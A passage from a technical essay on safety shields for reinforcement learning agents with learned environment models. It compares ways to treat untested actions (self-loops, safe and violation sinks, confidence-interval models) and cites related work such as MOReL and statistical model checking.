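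The same mechanism delays the recognition of traps. Suppose an agent on a slope slides into the pit whichever of its four moves it makes. After the first fall, the shield blocks the move that caused it but still permits the step onto the slope, because the three untested moves keep the slope's value at 1. The value drops to 0, and the shield blocks the step onto the slope, only after the agent has tried all four moves and fallen each time. The safe sink causes the same delay in the safety game. An action with a recorded violation never counts as safe, but an action does count as safe if it leads to a state where everything tried so far has ended in a violation.

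Merging similar slopes can shorten the delay, because falls from them are counted together. A larger set of actions lengthens it, because each additional action is another that can make the slope count as safe in the model.

### When staying put breaks the rule

The proof that a self-loop scores 1 assumed that the agent may stay in a safe state indefinitely, but some rules forbid this. Suppose the ledge crumbles, so the agent may spend at most three steps in a row on it, and there is a third action, "wait", whose effect is well known. A self-loop makes "side" behave in the model exactly like "wait".

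If the designer adds a step counter after completing the model, "wait" and "side" both leave the agent on the ledge and raise the counter by one. On the agent's first step there, a two-step shield permits "wait" and "side" and blocks "forward". On the second step it permits all three actions, which each score 0.9 because the agent must go forward after "wait" or "side". On the third step "wait" and "side" have a safety value of 0, so the shield permits only "forward". The shield therefore treats "side" in three different ways without ever having data on it. On the third step it blocks "side" for keeping the agent on the ledge too long, although the real action would take the agent off the ledge at once.

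The outcome changes if the counter is part of the abstraction, so that each learned state already includes the number of steps spent on the ledge. A self-loop then returns to the same state with the same count, so in the model the agent can repeat the untested action forever without reaching the time limit. Whether the completion is too strict or too lenient therefore depends on whether the designer adds the counter before or after the self-loops.

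The safe sink can also let the agent break timed rules. Waga and colleagues define the sink as safe regardless of the history recorded in the specification's state. Their water tank example requires at least three time steps between changes of the valve. Suppose the valve closed one step ago and the agent has never tried to reopen it in that state. The rule and the agent's last action are enough to show that opening it now is a violation. As defined, the shield permits it because the missing transition leads to the sink. A designer can avoid this by checking rules about the agent's own actions separately, since those checks require no model of the environment.

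Researchers in software testing met the problem with self-loops earlier. In model-based testing, engineers write a specification of how a system should respond to inputs, and a program generates tests from it. Specifications often leave out some inputs in some states, but a real system has to do something when those inputs arrive. A common remedy is angelic completion, which adds a self-loop for every input a state does not accept. Janssen and Tretmans (2019), in *Matching Implementations to Specifications*, show that the completed specification can violate the original.

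In Janssen and Tretmans' counterexample, a system silently moves into one of two states. In the first, it accepts an input a and must then produce an output x. In the second, it produces nothing, and the specification defines no response to a. Angelic completion adds a self-loop for a to the second state, so the system can receive a and stay silent. But the two states look the same from the outside, and the specification allows only x after a, so silence is an error. Janssen and Tretmans conclude that an input can be unspecified after a given history, but not simply in a given state. They repair the example by copying the first state's response to a into the second.

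Staying put is a definite behaviour, so a rule can forbid it. The two fields also differ in whether anyone can make the assumption true. In the coffee machine example in *Compositional Testing with IOCO* (van der Bijl, Rensink and Tretmans, 2003), the specification does not cover an error signal, and the implementation responds to one by returning the customer's money. It ignores the remaining unspecified inputs and stays in the same state. Engineers can build the machine to do this, but nobody can make an agent that steps off a ledge stay where it was.

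Van der Bijl and colleagues also show that leaving gaps in specifications can cause problems when components are combined. In their example, a coffee machine has one component that handles money and one that makes drinks. The drinks component may send an error signal, but the money component's specification doesn't cover that input. When the two specifications are combined, the error disappears from the joint specification, as though it were impossible. Two components that each meet their own specification can then form a machine that violates the joint specification. Van der Bijl and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when components are combined in this way if every specification covers every input. They recommend filling the gaps by demonic completion, which makes it explicit that the specification leaves the response open.

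In testing, leaving the response open gives the builder more ways to be correct. The safe sink is similar, because it accepts anything that happens after an action with no data. But a learned model has to predict what the environment will do. If anything may follow "side", the opponent in a safety game may choose the pit, so the shield should block the action. Waga and colleagues' shield allows the action only because they also assume that whatever follows is safe.

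### What happens after the agent has acted

A shield has to keep track of which model state the agent is in, and an untested action disrupts this even if it turns out to be harmless. With a safe sink, an untested action moves both the model and the shield to s⊥. Every action there leads back to s⊥, so the shield permits everything until the episode ends. Even if the agent returns one step later to a tile with ten recorded falls, the shield will not block an action that could cause another.

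An episode in Waga and colleagues' driving task lasts up to 45 steps, so a missing transition on step 5 could leave up to 40 steps without protection.

This can also happen after well-tested actions, because the data may include an action many times without covering every environment move that can follow it. In the water tank, opening the valve lets in 1 or 2 litres while 0 or 1 litre flows out, which makes four equally likely combinations. If a model state has n earlier records of "open", the probability that the next attempt produces a new combination is (3/4)ⁿ, or about 5.6% after ten records. Over 20 steps with the valve open, each in a state with ten records, the shield would have about a 69% chance of reaching the sink. More data and more merging reduce the problem, but early in training a shield built this way may be inactive for much of an episode.

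With the self-loop, the model stays in the ledge state while the agent moves elsewhere. A shield that follows only the completed model then keeps applying the ledge's list of permitted actions wherever the agent is. The algorithm of Tappler and colleagues avoids some of these errors because it also compares observations.

If "side" takes the agent to the goal, the observation doesn't match the ledge, and the algorithm loses track of the agent, but the mismatch at least reveals that the model is wrong. If "side" takes the agent to a second ledge that looks like the first, the observations match, and the shield carries on as if the agent hadn't moved. Nothing then reveals the error, and if the pit is on another side of the second ledge, the shield will block and permit the wrong actions.

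A program needs a rule for handling the mismatch. *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models* describes one for an agent that uses a learned model as memory, without a shield. When no successor matches, the program keeps the last known model state and sets a flag to show that tracking has failed. The flag stays set until the next episode starts from the initial state, even if the agent returns to a situation the model covers before then.

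The agent learns separate action values for flagged situations. If these situations bring high rewards, the agent returns to them more often, and the additional episodes eventually supply the missing transition. The flag helps a shield mainly by distinguishing "the agent is on the ledge" from "the agent was last seen on the ledge", but it does not determine which actions the shield should permit. Losing track of the current state temporarily reduces a learning agent's reward, but in a shield it may let the agent walk into a pit.

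The most direct repair is to resynchronise. The shield lists every model state whose observation matches the current one and permits only actions that are acceptable in all of them. In IOALERGIA's models, each candidate has at most one successor that fits the next observation, so the list never grows. If three states look like a ledge and only one has a "forward" transition to a bridge, only one candidate remains after the agent goes forward and sees a bridge.

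The list of candidates can also omit the true location from the start, because an untested action may lead to a part of the map that no episode has reached. This can happen even when some candidates match well. The candidates may also have no permitted action in common, and the shield then needs a fallback.

A designer could try to do better by learning a new model mid-episode, with the current episode added to the data. Merging never removes a recorded path, so the new model always contains a path that matches the agent's history so far. IOALERGIA can be fast enough for this. In the partial observability paper, a complete training run on the office map took about three seconds.

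The node for the agent's current position has no data on what comes next, so IOALERGIA merges it into a state with the same observation, as it does with the last node of an episode cut short by the step limit. This is much like resynchronising by observation, except that the algorithm picks one candidate state and keeps no record of any others. If no state has the same observation, the node becomes a new state in which every action is unseen, and a completion that treats unseen actions as harmless permits them all.

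Resetting the environment after a mismatch avoids having to guess the agent's position in the model, because that position is known at the start of an episode. By then, the outcome of the untested action is already recorded. However, the agent can discover only one missing transition per episode. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but a car on a road cannot instantly return to its starting point.

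If a reset is impossible, the shield can permit the untested action and revert to caution if tracking then fails. It sets the flag and from then on uses the strict list from all matching states, or a fixed action such as braking if the list is empty. The shield is therefore optimistic for one step at a time. The agent can still find out where "side" leads, and if it lands beside a pit that the model covers, the shield can block the moves that have led to falls there.

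## Treating an unseen action as a violation

The opposite completion assumes that an action without data leads straight to an accident. Tappler and colleagues choose it for their final shield, the one that stays in place after training. They add a state that violates the specification, the violation sink, and make it the only outcome of every unseen state-action pair. An unsafe state has V = 0 at every horizon, so for every unseen action a

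val(s, a, k) = 1 · V(sink, k − 1) = 0,

however safe the action really is.

On the ledge, "side" now scores 0, while "forward" keeps its 0.9 as long as the goal still counts as safe forever. The cut-off is 0.855, so the shield permits "forward" and blocks "side". An absolute threshold with θ = 0.15 gives the same result. With θ = 0.05, neither action passes, and the fallback selects "forward". A shield that used the real 50% risk of "side" would make the same decisions. But "side" would also score 0 if it always reached the goal, and the agent can't collect the data to correct that score while the shield blocks the action.

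### Leaving the action out of the model

A designer can get nearly the same shield without adding anything. If the estimate of an unseen action's outcomes is zero for every successor, as in Galesloot and colleagues' formula, the sum that defines the action's safety value is 0, the same as for an action certain to cause a violation. The usual algorithm for the safety game also blocks an action with no recorded transition.

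The two approaches differ when the data covers an action under some of the environment's moves but not others. Suppose the agent has gone forward only in calm wind. If the model leaves out the transition for going forward in a gust, the imagined opponent cannot choose a gust, and the shield permits "forward". If the model instead sends that transition to the violation sink, the opponent chooses the gust and the shield blocks "forward".

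Treating every missing transition as a violation can leave the agent with no allowed actions. In the water tank of Waga and colleagues, each input to the model pairs a valve command, "open" or "close", with an inflow of 0, 1 or 2 litres. An open valve always lets in at least 1 litre and a closed one lets in none, so "open" with 0 and "close" with 1 or 2 never occur. Their transitions stay missing however much data the agent collects. If every missing transition led to the violation sink, the shield would block both actions in every state for ever. The designer has to reserve the sink for actions with no data at all, or specify which environment moves are possible.

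### What a score of zero guarantees

If every merge was correct and all the other probabilities in the model are exact, the violation sink can only lower safety values, because no real outcome is worse than a certain violation. Any action that passes an absolute threshold of 1 − θ therefore offers at least that chance of staying safe for h steps, provided the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards.

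A relative threshold has no such guarantee, because it depends on the best action, which may be unseen. If "side" were perfectly safe, the true cut-off on the ledge would be 0.95, and "forward" would fall below it. The shield would still permit "forward" and block "side".

In practice the other probabilities are estimates too. "Forward" reached the goal in 18 of 20 attempts, and a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The completion does not account for this uncertainty. It also treats an action tried once very differently from one never tried. If the agent tries "side" once and happens to reach the goal, the score of "side" rises from 0 to 1, the cut-off rises to 0.95, and the shield blocks "forward", which brings back the forced choice that the harmless completions produced.

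In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm estimation errors do by themselves. They sampled every state-action pair in their test environments between 10 and 20,000 times. Shields computed from the raw frequencies still often missed the required safety probability when the number of samples was small or moderate. A violation sink could not have prevented these failures, because it only affects unseen pairs and there were none. The evaluation was small, with 15 episodes per measurement and three training runs.

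### When the goal counts as an accident

The violation sink can also fail because of how it interacts with the formulas from earlier sections. The failures described here and under the next two headings are derived from those formulas, not taken from reported experiments.

In the grid worlds of Tappler and colleagues an episode ends at the goal, so the records show no action there. Their rule, as they state it, applies to every pair without a defined outcome and makes no exception for the goal. If a designer follows it literally, every action at the goal leads to the violation sink and V(goal, 1) = 0. Then

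val(ledge, forward, 2) = 18/20 · 0 + 2/20 · 0 = 0.

Both actions on the ledge now have a value of 0, so the cut-off is 0.95 × 0 = 0. The relative rule blocks an action only if its value is below the cut-off, so it blocks neither. The shield therefore permits "side", the action that the completion was supposed to rule out.

The problem is worse if the agent can also wait on the ledge and has often done so safely. "Wait" then scores 1 and "forward" scores 0, so the shield blocks "forward" and the agent never reaches the goal. On a grid map, an agent can usually wait by walking into a wall.

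The designer can prevent this by making the goal safe and absorbing before applying the completion, with P(goal | goal, a) = 1 for every action a. The goal then has no unseen pairs left, and "forward" scores 0.9 again. The designer can also change the specification. Galesloot and colleagues use "not unsafe until target", which counts an episode as a success once the agent reaches a target state, whatever happens later.

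A designer should make a final state safe only if it really ends the task. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes termination, after which nothing more can happen, from truncation, where a time limit stops the recording but the environment would have carried on. If the designer made the last state of every record safe, a state next to a pit would count as permanently safe if an agent ran out of time there.

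### When every action scores zero

A state can also have no data on any action, for example if the step limit ended an episode there and the model-learning algorithm found no other state to merge it with. Every action then scores 0, so an absolute threshold blocks them all and a relative threshold blocks none. Before the first episode, the model has no data on any action in any state, so a relative shield with a violation sink permits every action at first.

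Suppose the agent has completed one episode of ten actions, the last of which led into a pit, and no states merge. With h = 2, the recorded action scores 1 in each of the first eight states and the alternatives score 0, so the shield makes the agent repeat what it did before. In the last two states the recorded action also scores 0, because the pit is within two steps. Every action there scores 0, so the shield permits them all, including the move into the pit.

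The sink also gives the same score to a certain fall and an unknown outcome. Suppose an agent on a slope has four moves, three of which have always ended in the pit and one of which is untested. All four score 0, so a relative shield permits them all. If the designer left the untested move out of the model instead, the shield would permit only the three that have always ended in the pit. Only the untested move might save the agent, so a sensible rule would break ties at zero in its favour.

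The outcome would reverse if one of the three tested moves had succeeded once in 100 attempts. That move would score 0.01 and the cut-off would be 0.0095, so the shield would block the untested action and force the agent to repeat one that fails 99% of the time. A designer who uses a relative threshold therefore needs a separate check for states where the best value is very low.

### How far the caution spreads

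If every untested action leads to a sink state that counts as a violation, a safety value is the highest probability of staying safe for h steps using only tested actions. A well-tested action can therefore have a low value if it leads to states where no tested action is likely to keep the agent safe.

Suppose the agent has driven once along a one-way lane of 50 tiles, always going forward, until the time limit stopped the recording on the last tile. No action has any data on that tile. If the horizon h is 10 steps, "forward" scores 0 on the last ten tiles, one for each step of the horizon, because from any of them the agent would run out of tested actions within ten steps.

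On the tile just before this zone, "forward" still scores 1. An absolute shield therefore lets the agent drive into the zone, where the shield has no action to permit. A longer horizon only moves the start of the zone back. The safety game has no horizon, so the entire lane counts as lost. The shield then keeps the agent out of the lane if there is another route. A relative shield permits everything inside the zone, so a longer horizon makes it ineffective on more tiles.

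Low values for unseen actions spread between states less easily than high values did, because the calculation uses the best action in each state. One unseen action was enough to raise a state's value to 1 under the harmless completions, but under the violation sink, one tested way to stay safe is enough to keep the value high. The lane would therefore cause no trouble if the agent had also tested stopping there. At the gate from the previous section, the shield now permits both "path" and "detour" and then blocks "side" on the ledge, so the agent avoids the 50% risk it was forced to take under the harmless completions.

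A related problem arises in model-based reinforcement learning when simulated runs of a fixed length can reach some states only on their last step. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that errors at these states can spread to all the others.

### A state with no permitted action

An absolute shield needs a fallback for states where no action passes, such as taking the least bad action. In their experiments, Brorholt and colleagues used a fallback that allows actions within 0.01 of the best safety value. They found that their cautious shields relied on it for most decisions until the first model update, after 1,000 episodes, because every action seemed unsafe.

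That fallback cannot help if every action scores 0, because all the actions tie for best. The designer can break many of these ties by using shorter horizons. The algorithm already calculates val(s, a, k) for every k from 1 to h, so the shield can choose the action whose value stays positive for the largest k. In the one-way lane this selects "forward", which only postpones the problem until the last tile but gives the agent or its operator some time.

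Another plan is to stop, which suits a delivery robot in a corridor better than a drone in the air or a car on a motorway. If nobody has recorded what stopping does in the current state, stopping is itself an unseen action, and the designer needs some other reason to trust it, such as knowledge of how the machine's brakes work.

The shield can also hand control to a separate policy built for safety. *RECREG* (2026), for example, trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state and uses that policy's action whenever the shield rejects the agent's own.

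If the designer doesn't specify what the agent should do when no action counts as safe, the agent follows the software's default behaviour. In Waga and colleagues' tests of safe padding, the agent explored in these cases just as it would have without a shield.

### MOReL and its halting state

The violation sink resembles a well-known construction in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) learns a model from the records and sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. Every unknown pair leads to an added state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a fixed penalty at every step. The method then searches for the policy that earns the most reward in this pessimistic model.

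A pair is known if the designer can guarantee that the predicted probabilities are within a distance α of the true ones. This is different from having a record of the pair. A neural network may predict an untried action accurately because it resembles recorded ones, but the pair is still unknown if the designer cannot guarantee that accuracy. Since the true probabilities are not available, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks from different starting weights and treat a pair as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a chosen threshold.

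Their main theorem limits how far the pessimistic model can overstate the value of a policy. If the distribution of starting states is exact and the penalty equals the largest possible reward R, the excess is at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²,

where the discount factor γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, this bound is wider than the entire range of possible values unless α is below about 1%. The same reasoning gives a simpler bound for a shield with a violation sink: it overstates a safety value by at most h · α. A two-step shield with α = 0.05 could therefore be wrong by 0.1, and a 100-step shield would need α = 0.001 for the same accuracy.

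MOReL also gives less weight to unknown actions that are further in the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unknown action 100 steps ahead affects a policy's value with a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A shield gives full weight to any unknown action within its horizon and none to later ones. A policy in MOReL may also run some risk of reaching HALT to gain more reward, whereas a shield's threshold does not depend on reward.

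On simulated walking robots, MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. Planning in a learned model without HALT did about as well as some of the earlier methods, but on several robots its performance fell after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. Kidambi and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy exploiting errors in the model. Pessimism did not make up for poor data. The four-legged robot scored 1,001 with records from an untrained policy that acted at random, compared with 3,663 with records from a partly trained policy.

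Later work has kept the idea but handles the penalty differently. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that MOReL needed extensive tuning of the disagreement threshold before it could simulate about half an episode at a time. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still sends uncertain pairs to an absorbing state, but gives a reward of zero there instead of a large penalty. Zero is pessimistic only if the agent could expect more reward elsewhere. In Tappler and colleagues' grid worlds, each step reduces the reward by 0.5, so an agent that had not yet found the goal would do better to halt than to keep looking.

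*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that pessimistic policies did better in its experiments when the task stayed the same after offline training, while optimistic ones adapted better when the task changed. Its method therefore trains a range of policies and chooses among them as the agent acts, instead of fixing the degree of caution in advance.

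### Needless blocking

The main objection to the violation sink is that it blocks unseen actions without evidence that they are dangerous. Waga and colleagues make the same objection to omitting unseen actions. Brorholt and colleagues add that a cautious shield cannot distinguish actions known to be risky from those with too little data to judge. It may therefore keep the agent out of large safe areas, preventing it from collecting the data that would correct the mistake.

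Ni and colleagues show the drawback in a simple setting where an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. The data cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always plays this familiar arm, even if the other pays far more. An agent that instead averages over what the unknown arm might be worth tries it briefly and then settles on the better one. Its small loss when the unknown arm is worse is outweighed by a large gain when that arm is better. Their full method, which has no explicit penalty for uncertainty, was competitive with leading cautious methods across 33 datasets and achieved new best results on 7.

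These experiments measure average reward, and a wasted turn on a slot machine lowers it only slightly. An agent that tries "side" to see what happens may fall into the pit, and if the fall destroys it, it can't make up the loss with later successes. The argument for trying unknown actions is therefore much weaker where a single violation is unacceptable.

A cautious shield can also make an agent less safe. In Brorholt and colleagues' aircraft task, the agent has to keep its distance from another plane. With their default pessimistic shield, which uses worst-case estimates rather than a violation sink, the final policy had an 8.3% chance of an unsafe episode, compared with 7.3% for an agent trained without a shield. They explain that the agent found an imperfect route early on, which then looked safer than the less explored alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. A violation sink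 could have the same effect, since it scores every untested alternative at 0.

The answer to this objection depends partly on what the agent still has to learn. Tappler and colleagues accept that the violation sink would prevent exploration during training, but they consider it reasonable for a final shield to block behaviour the agent has not explored enough. Some of the lost performance is also unavoidable. Kidambi and colleagues prove that if the best policy needs actions missing from the records, any method that learns only from those records will, in the worst case, fall well short of it.

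Blocking untried actions may also do little harm to a trained agent's performance, because in familiar states the agent usually prefers actions it has tried many times. In rarely visited states, however, it may prefer an untried action. If its table of expected rewards starts at zero and each step has a reward of -0.5, an untried action can score higher than every tried one because nothing has lowered its score. The violation sink blocks that action if some tried action in the state has a safety value above zero.

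## Grading caution by the amount of data

With the violation sink, a single attempt that avoids the pit raises the safety value of "side" from 0 to 1, although an action that leads to the pit half the time has a 50% chance of avoiding it on one attempt. Even ten safe attempts are weak evidence. An action with a 5% risk of disaster on each attempt has about a 60% chance of causing none in ten attempts (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the model then assigns it no risk.

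An interval model replaces each estimated probability with a range that gets narrower as the amount of data grows. Untried actions don't need a separate rule, because the model already gives them the widest possible range.

### Ranges for a probability

Suppose an action has produced some outcome k times in n attempts. The designer chooses an allowed error δ, which caps the chance that the range misses the true probability. The simplest range comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which IOALERGIA also uses to decide on merges:

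k/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), cut off at 0 and 1.

With δ = 0.05 and n = 20, the margin is about 0.30. "Forward" reached the goal in 90% of its 20 attempts, so its true success rate should lie between 0.60 and 1. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts.

Hoeffding's margin depends on n but not on k, so it is the same for an action that succeeds half the time as for one that has never failed. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses both numbers. Its lower bound is the success rate at which a record as good as the observed one, or better, would have a probability of only δ/2. If "forward" really succeeded 68.3% of the time, it would have a 2.5% chance of reaching the goal in 18 or more of 20 attempts, so 0.683 is the lower bound. The upper bound works the same way in the other direction and comes to 0.988. After n attempts that all succeeded, the lower bound has a simple form:

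(δ/2)^(1/n).

*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares several such methods and finds that Clopper–Pearson gives the narrowest ranges for probabilities close to 0 or 1. These probabilities matter most to a shield, because a useful action should almost never cause an accident. The table shows both methods on the ledge with δ = 0.05.

| Record | Simple estimate of success | Hoeffding range | Clopper–Pearson range |
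|---|---|---|---|
| "forward", 18 successes in 20 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| "side", no attempts | none | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| "side", 1 success in 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.03 to 1 |
| "side", 10 successes in 10 | 1 | 0.57 to 1 | 0.69 to 1 |
| "side", 100 successes in 100 | 1 | 0.86 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 |

The choice of confidence bound can change the amount of data a shield needs by a factor of ten or more. If every attempt succeeds, establishing a success rate of at least 95% takes 72 attempts with the Clopper–Pearson bound and 738 with the Hoeffding bound. Establishing a rate of at least 99% takes 368 and 18,445 attempts, respectively.

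### Worst case and best case

A range does not tell the shield which probability to use. Brorholt and colleagues call a shield robust if it uses the worst probabilities the data allow and optimistic if it uses the best. The calculation of safety values stays almost the same. For a robust shield,

val(s, a, k) = the smallest Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, k − 1),

where P may be any set of probabilities that lie within their ranges and add up to 1. To find the smallest sum, a program first gives every outcome its lower bound. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the outcome that has the lowest value and moving on whenever one reaches its upper bound. An optimistic shield starts with the outcome that has the highest value.

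With the Clopper–Pearson ranges, the robust value of "forward" is 0.683, and that of the untried "side" is 0. The relative rule with λ = 0.95 has a cut-off of 0.649, so the shield permits "forward" and blocks "side". One recorded success raises the robust value of "side" to 0.025, which doesn't change the decision. The shield permits "side" after nine successes without a fall, and after twelve, the value of "side" is high enough that the shield blocks "forward". If "side" fails half the time, nine straight successes have a probability of 1 in 512. With simple estimates, one success with "side" is enough for the shield to block "forward".

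The drawback is that a robust shield also lowers the value of actions the agent has tried. Suppose the designer uses an absolute threshold and tolerates a 15% risk. "Forward" is acceptable if its true risk is 10%, but the shield blocks it until its robust value reaches 0.85. If one attempt in ten keeps ending in the pit, that takes a little over 200 attempts. Until then, no action on the ledge passes, and the shield has to use its fallback. The violation sink would have permitted "forward" from the start.

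An optimistic shield gives "forward" a value of 0.988 and "side" a value of 1. Both are above the cut-off of 0.95, so the shield permits both. The self-loop and the safe sink forced the agent to take "side" because they assigned an optimistic value only to the untested action. Applying the same optimism to both actions removes that bias as long as data on both are scarce. The bias returns when the upper bound for "forward" falls below 0.95, after a little over 100 attempts at the same success rate. By then the data show fairly clearly that "forward" has a risk above 5%, but there is no evidence that "side" is any better.

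Optimism also slows the response to accidents. If the first attempt at "side" ends in the pit, the action's upper bound is still 0.975, so the shield allows a second attempt. A second fall lowers the bound to 0.842, and the shield blocks the action. A shield that used simple estimates would have blocked it after the first fall.

### No attempts at all

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) describes a calculation that makes the link with the earlier completions exact. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event in a system by running the system many times. The paper's algorithm computes a lower bound on the probability of each recorded outcome. These bounds add up to less than 1, leaving some probability unassigned. The algorithm gives this leftover probability a value of 0 for a pessimistic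 result and 1 for an optimistic one.

In one example, an action has led to a dead end four times in five attempts and to the target once. With an allowed error of 0.1 for each bound, the margin is 0.48. Five attempts are therefore enough to conclude that the probability of reaching the dead end is at least 0.32 and the probability of reaching the target is at most 0.68.

If an action has never been tried, the leftover probability is 1, so the action's pessimistic value is 0 and its optimistic value is 1. A robust shield therefore scores the action exactly as the violation sink does, and an optimistic shield scores it as the safe sink does. Each shield then has the same problems as the corresponding completion.

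If the designer knows the transition graph, meaning which outcomes each action can have but not their probabilities, the leftover probability can go only to outcomes that the graph allows. Ashok and colleagues therefore replace 0 with the lowest value among the possible successors and 1 with the highest. Suppose a map shows that "side" can lead only to the goal or to a broad terrace where the agent can safely stand still. Both have a value of 1, so "side" also has a robust value of 1, although nobody has tried it. If "side" can lead to the pit, its robust value stays at 0.

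The graph can also rule out an action. On the slope where all four moves slide into the pit, an optimistic shield with the graph gives each move a value of 0 and blocks the step onto the slope before the first fall instead of after the fourth. An action can also get a value between 0 and 1 from the state it leads to. If the ledge is the only possible outcome of "path" at the gate, "path" gets the ledge's robust value of 0.683 (with a long enough horizon) before the agent has ever tried it.

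Ashok and colleagues assume that the designer knows how many outcomes an action has, but not which ones. This makes it possible to tell when every outcome has been observed, but not whether an action with no data is safe. Once there are data, knowing the number helps a great deal. In 30-minute runs on 16 benchmark problems, the algorithm narrowed the final probability to a range of less than 0.1 on all 16 when it was given the number of outcomes. Without it, the algorithm did so on only six, and on five the range still ran from 0 to 1.

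Learned models like those Tappler and colleagues use don't come with a known graph. IOALERGIA infers the states from the records, so nobody can list in advance where an action in one of those states may lead. Assuming a known graph suits cases where engineers can get the states and possible moves from a map or a physical description, and only the chances of slipping or drifting are unknown.

### Ruling out a hidden outcome

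If the graph is unknown, an outcome that has never occurred may still be possible. More attempts without seeing it make this less likely but never rule it out, because its probability might be too small for the data to detect. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that this makes statistical guarantees over unlimited time impossible in general. A single missed transition, however improbable, can change the probability of eventually reaching some state from 0 to 1.

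A shield with a finite horizon is less affected, but the effect grows with the horizon. Suppose the agent has waited on the ledge 1,000 times, safely each time. The lower bound for "wait" is 0.025^(1/1000), or 0.996. If "wait" is the agent's best option, a two-step robust shield gives it a value of 0.993. A 100-step shield raises the bound to the 100th power, which gives 0.69. Over unlimited time the value would be 0, even though every recorded wait was safe.

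The usual remedy is to assume a minimum probability p_min for every possible outcome. An outcome then either never happens or happens with a probability of at least p_min. If the lower bounds of the outcomes on record add up to more than 1 − p_min, there is no room for another one, and the shield can treat the record as complete. For "wait", with a single outcome that always repeats, the condition is

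(τ/2)^(1/n) > 1 − p_min,

where τ is the allowed error for that one range. With τ = 0.05, this takes 72 attempts if p_min is 0.05 and 368 if it is 0.01. After 1,000 attempts, the shield can therefore rule out hidden outcomes under either assumption. The only outcome left is staying on the ledge, so "wait" has a value of 1 at every horizon.

Actions with several outcomes need far more data under this rule, because the lower bound on each outcome's probability is below the true value. If "forward" keeps reaching the goal nine times out of ten, ruling out a third outcome with p_min = 0.05 takes about 600 attempts. Ashok and colleagues use a more direct argument to check whether an agent can leave a region where it seems to be stuck. If an event has a probability of at least p_min, the probability of not seeing it in n attempts is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. This bound drops below 0.05 after 59 attempts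 for p_min = 0.05 and after 299 for p_min = 0.01, regardless of how likely each of the other outcomes is. A designer who only needs to know whether an action can end in an accident could use the same test.

The shield's reliability then depends on whether p_min is right. Suppose the designer assumes 0.01, but a gust blows the waiting agent off the ledge with probability 0.001 at each step. The agent has a 69% chance of making 368 attempts at waiting without being blown off, after which the shield treats waiting as perfectly safe. But an agent that waits 100 steps has about a 10% chance of falling.

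Ashok and colleagues consider the assumption fairly light in many realistic cases, such as chemical reactions, where scientists typically know bounds on the reaction rates. Kueffner and colleagues also report the opposite view, that for things like error rates, the set of possible outcomes is easier to know than the smallest probability. The second view seems more convincing for a shield, because the accidents that designers most want to prevent are often rare, and a minimum probability can wrongly exclude rare accidents.

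### Many ranges, one allowance for error

A range with an allowed error of 0.05 may miss the true probability one time in 20. A model contains thousands of ranges, so some of them would almost certainly be wrong. For the entire model to be right with 95% probability, the allowed errors of all its ranges have to add up to no more than 0.05.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divide the allowed error equally among the ranges, one for each possible transition. If the graph is unknown, any action in any state could lead to any other state, so a model with |S| states and |A| actions has |S|² · |A| possible transitions. One of their test environments, a grid with 225 cells and five actions, has 253,125 possible transitions, so each range has an allowed error of about 0.0000002. Ruling out a hidden outcome then takes 315 attempts instead of 72, and the 368 rise to about 1,600. The increase is modest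 for an error 250,000 times smaller because the number of attempts depends only on the error's logarithm, but it applies to every action in every state.

Knowing the graph reduces the amount of data needed, since only transitions that exist need a range. Meggendorfer and colleagues list other ways to reduce it. An action with a single possible outcome needs no data, because its probability must be 1. An action with two outcomes needs only one range, since the other follows from it. On the ledge, for example, a lower bound of 0.683 for the goal means an upper bound of 0.317 for the pit. Combined with better statistical methods, these reductions cut the number of samples by up to a factor of 100 in their experiments.

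The formulas above hold for a number of attempts fixed in advance, so they may not hold if the designer recomputes the shield during training. If the program checks the ranges after every episode and permits "side" as soon as its lower bound is high enough, it is more likely to do so just after a lucky streak, when the lower bound is too high. Kueffner and colleagues show that many published methods in statistical model checking make this mistake by repeating their calculation until the result looks precise enough. With enough repetitions, the observed frequency will at some point fall outside any margin that shrinks like 1/√n, purely by chance.

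Ashok and colleagues avoid the mistake by giving each new calculation half the allowed error of the one before. With an initial total of 0.05, this makes Hoeffding's margin about 70% wider for the same data by the tenth calculation. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid together, however often the program checks them. Combined with other improvements, this approach needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best tool. They also found no case where existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality reliably fail, because its margins are so wide. A designer who switches to the narrower Clopper–Pearson ranges loses some of that protection and has more reason to correct for repeated checks.

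### A budget for violations

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine Clopper–Pearson ranges with a shield that limits the total risk over an episode. The shield tracks a violation budget, which is how much probability of breaking the safety rule the agent is still allowed. The budget starts at p, the total risk the designer accepts.

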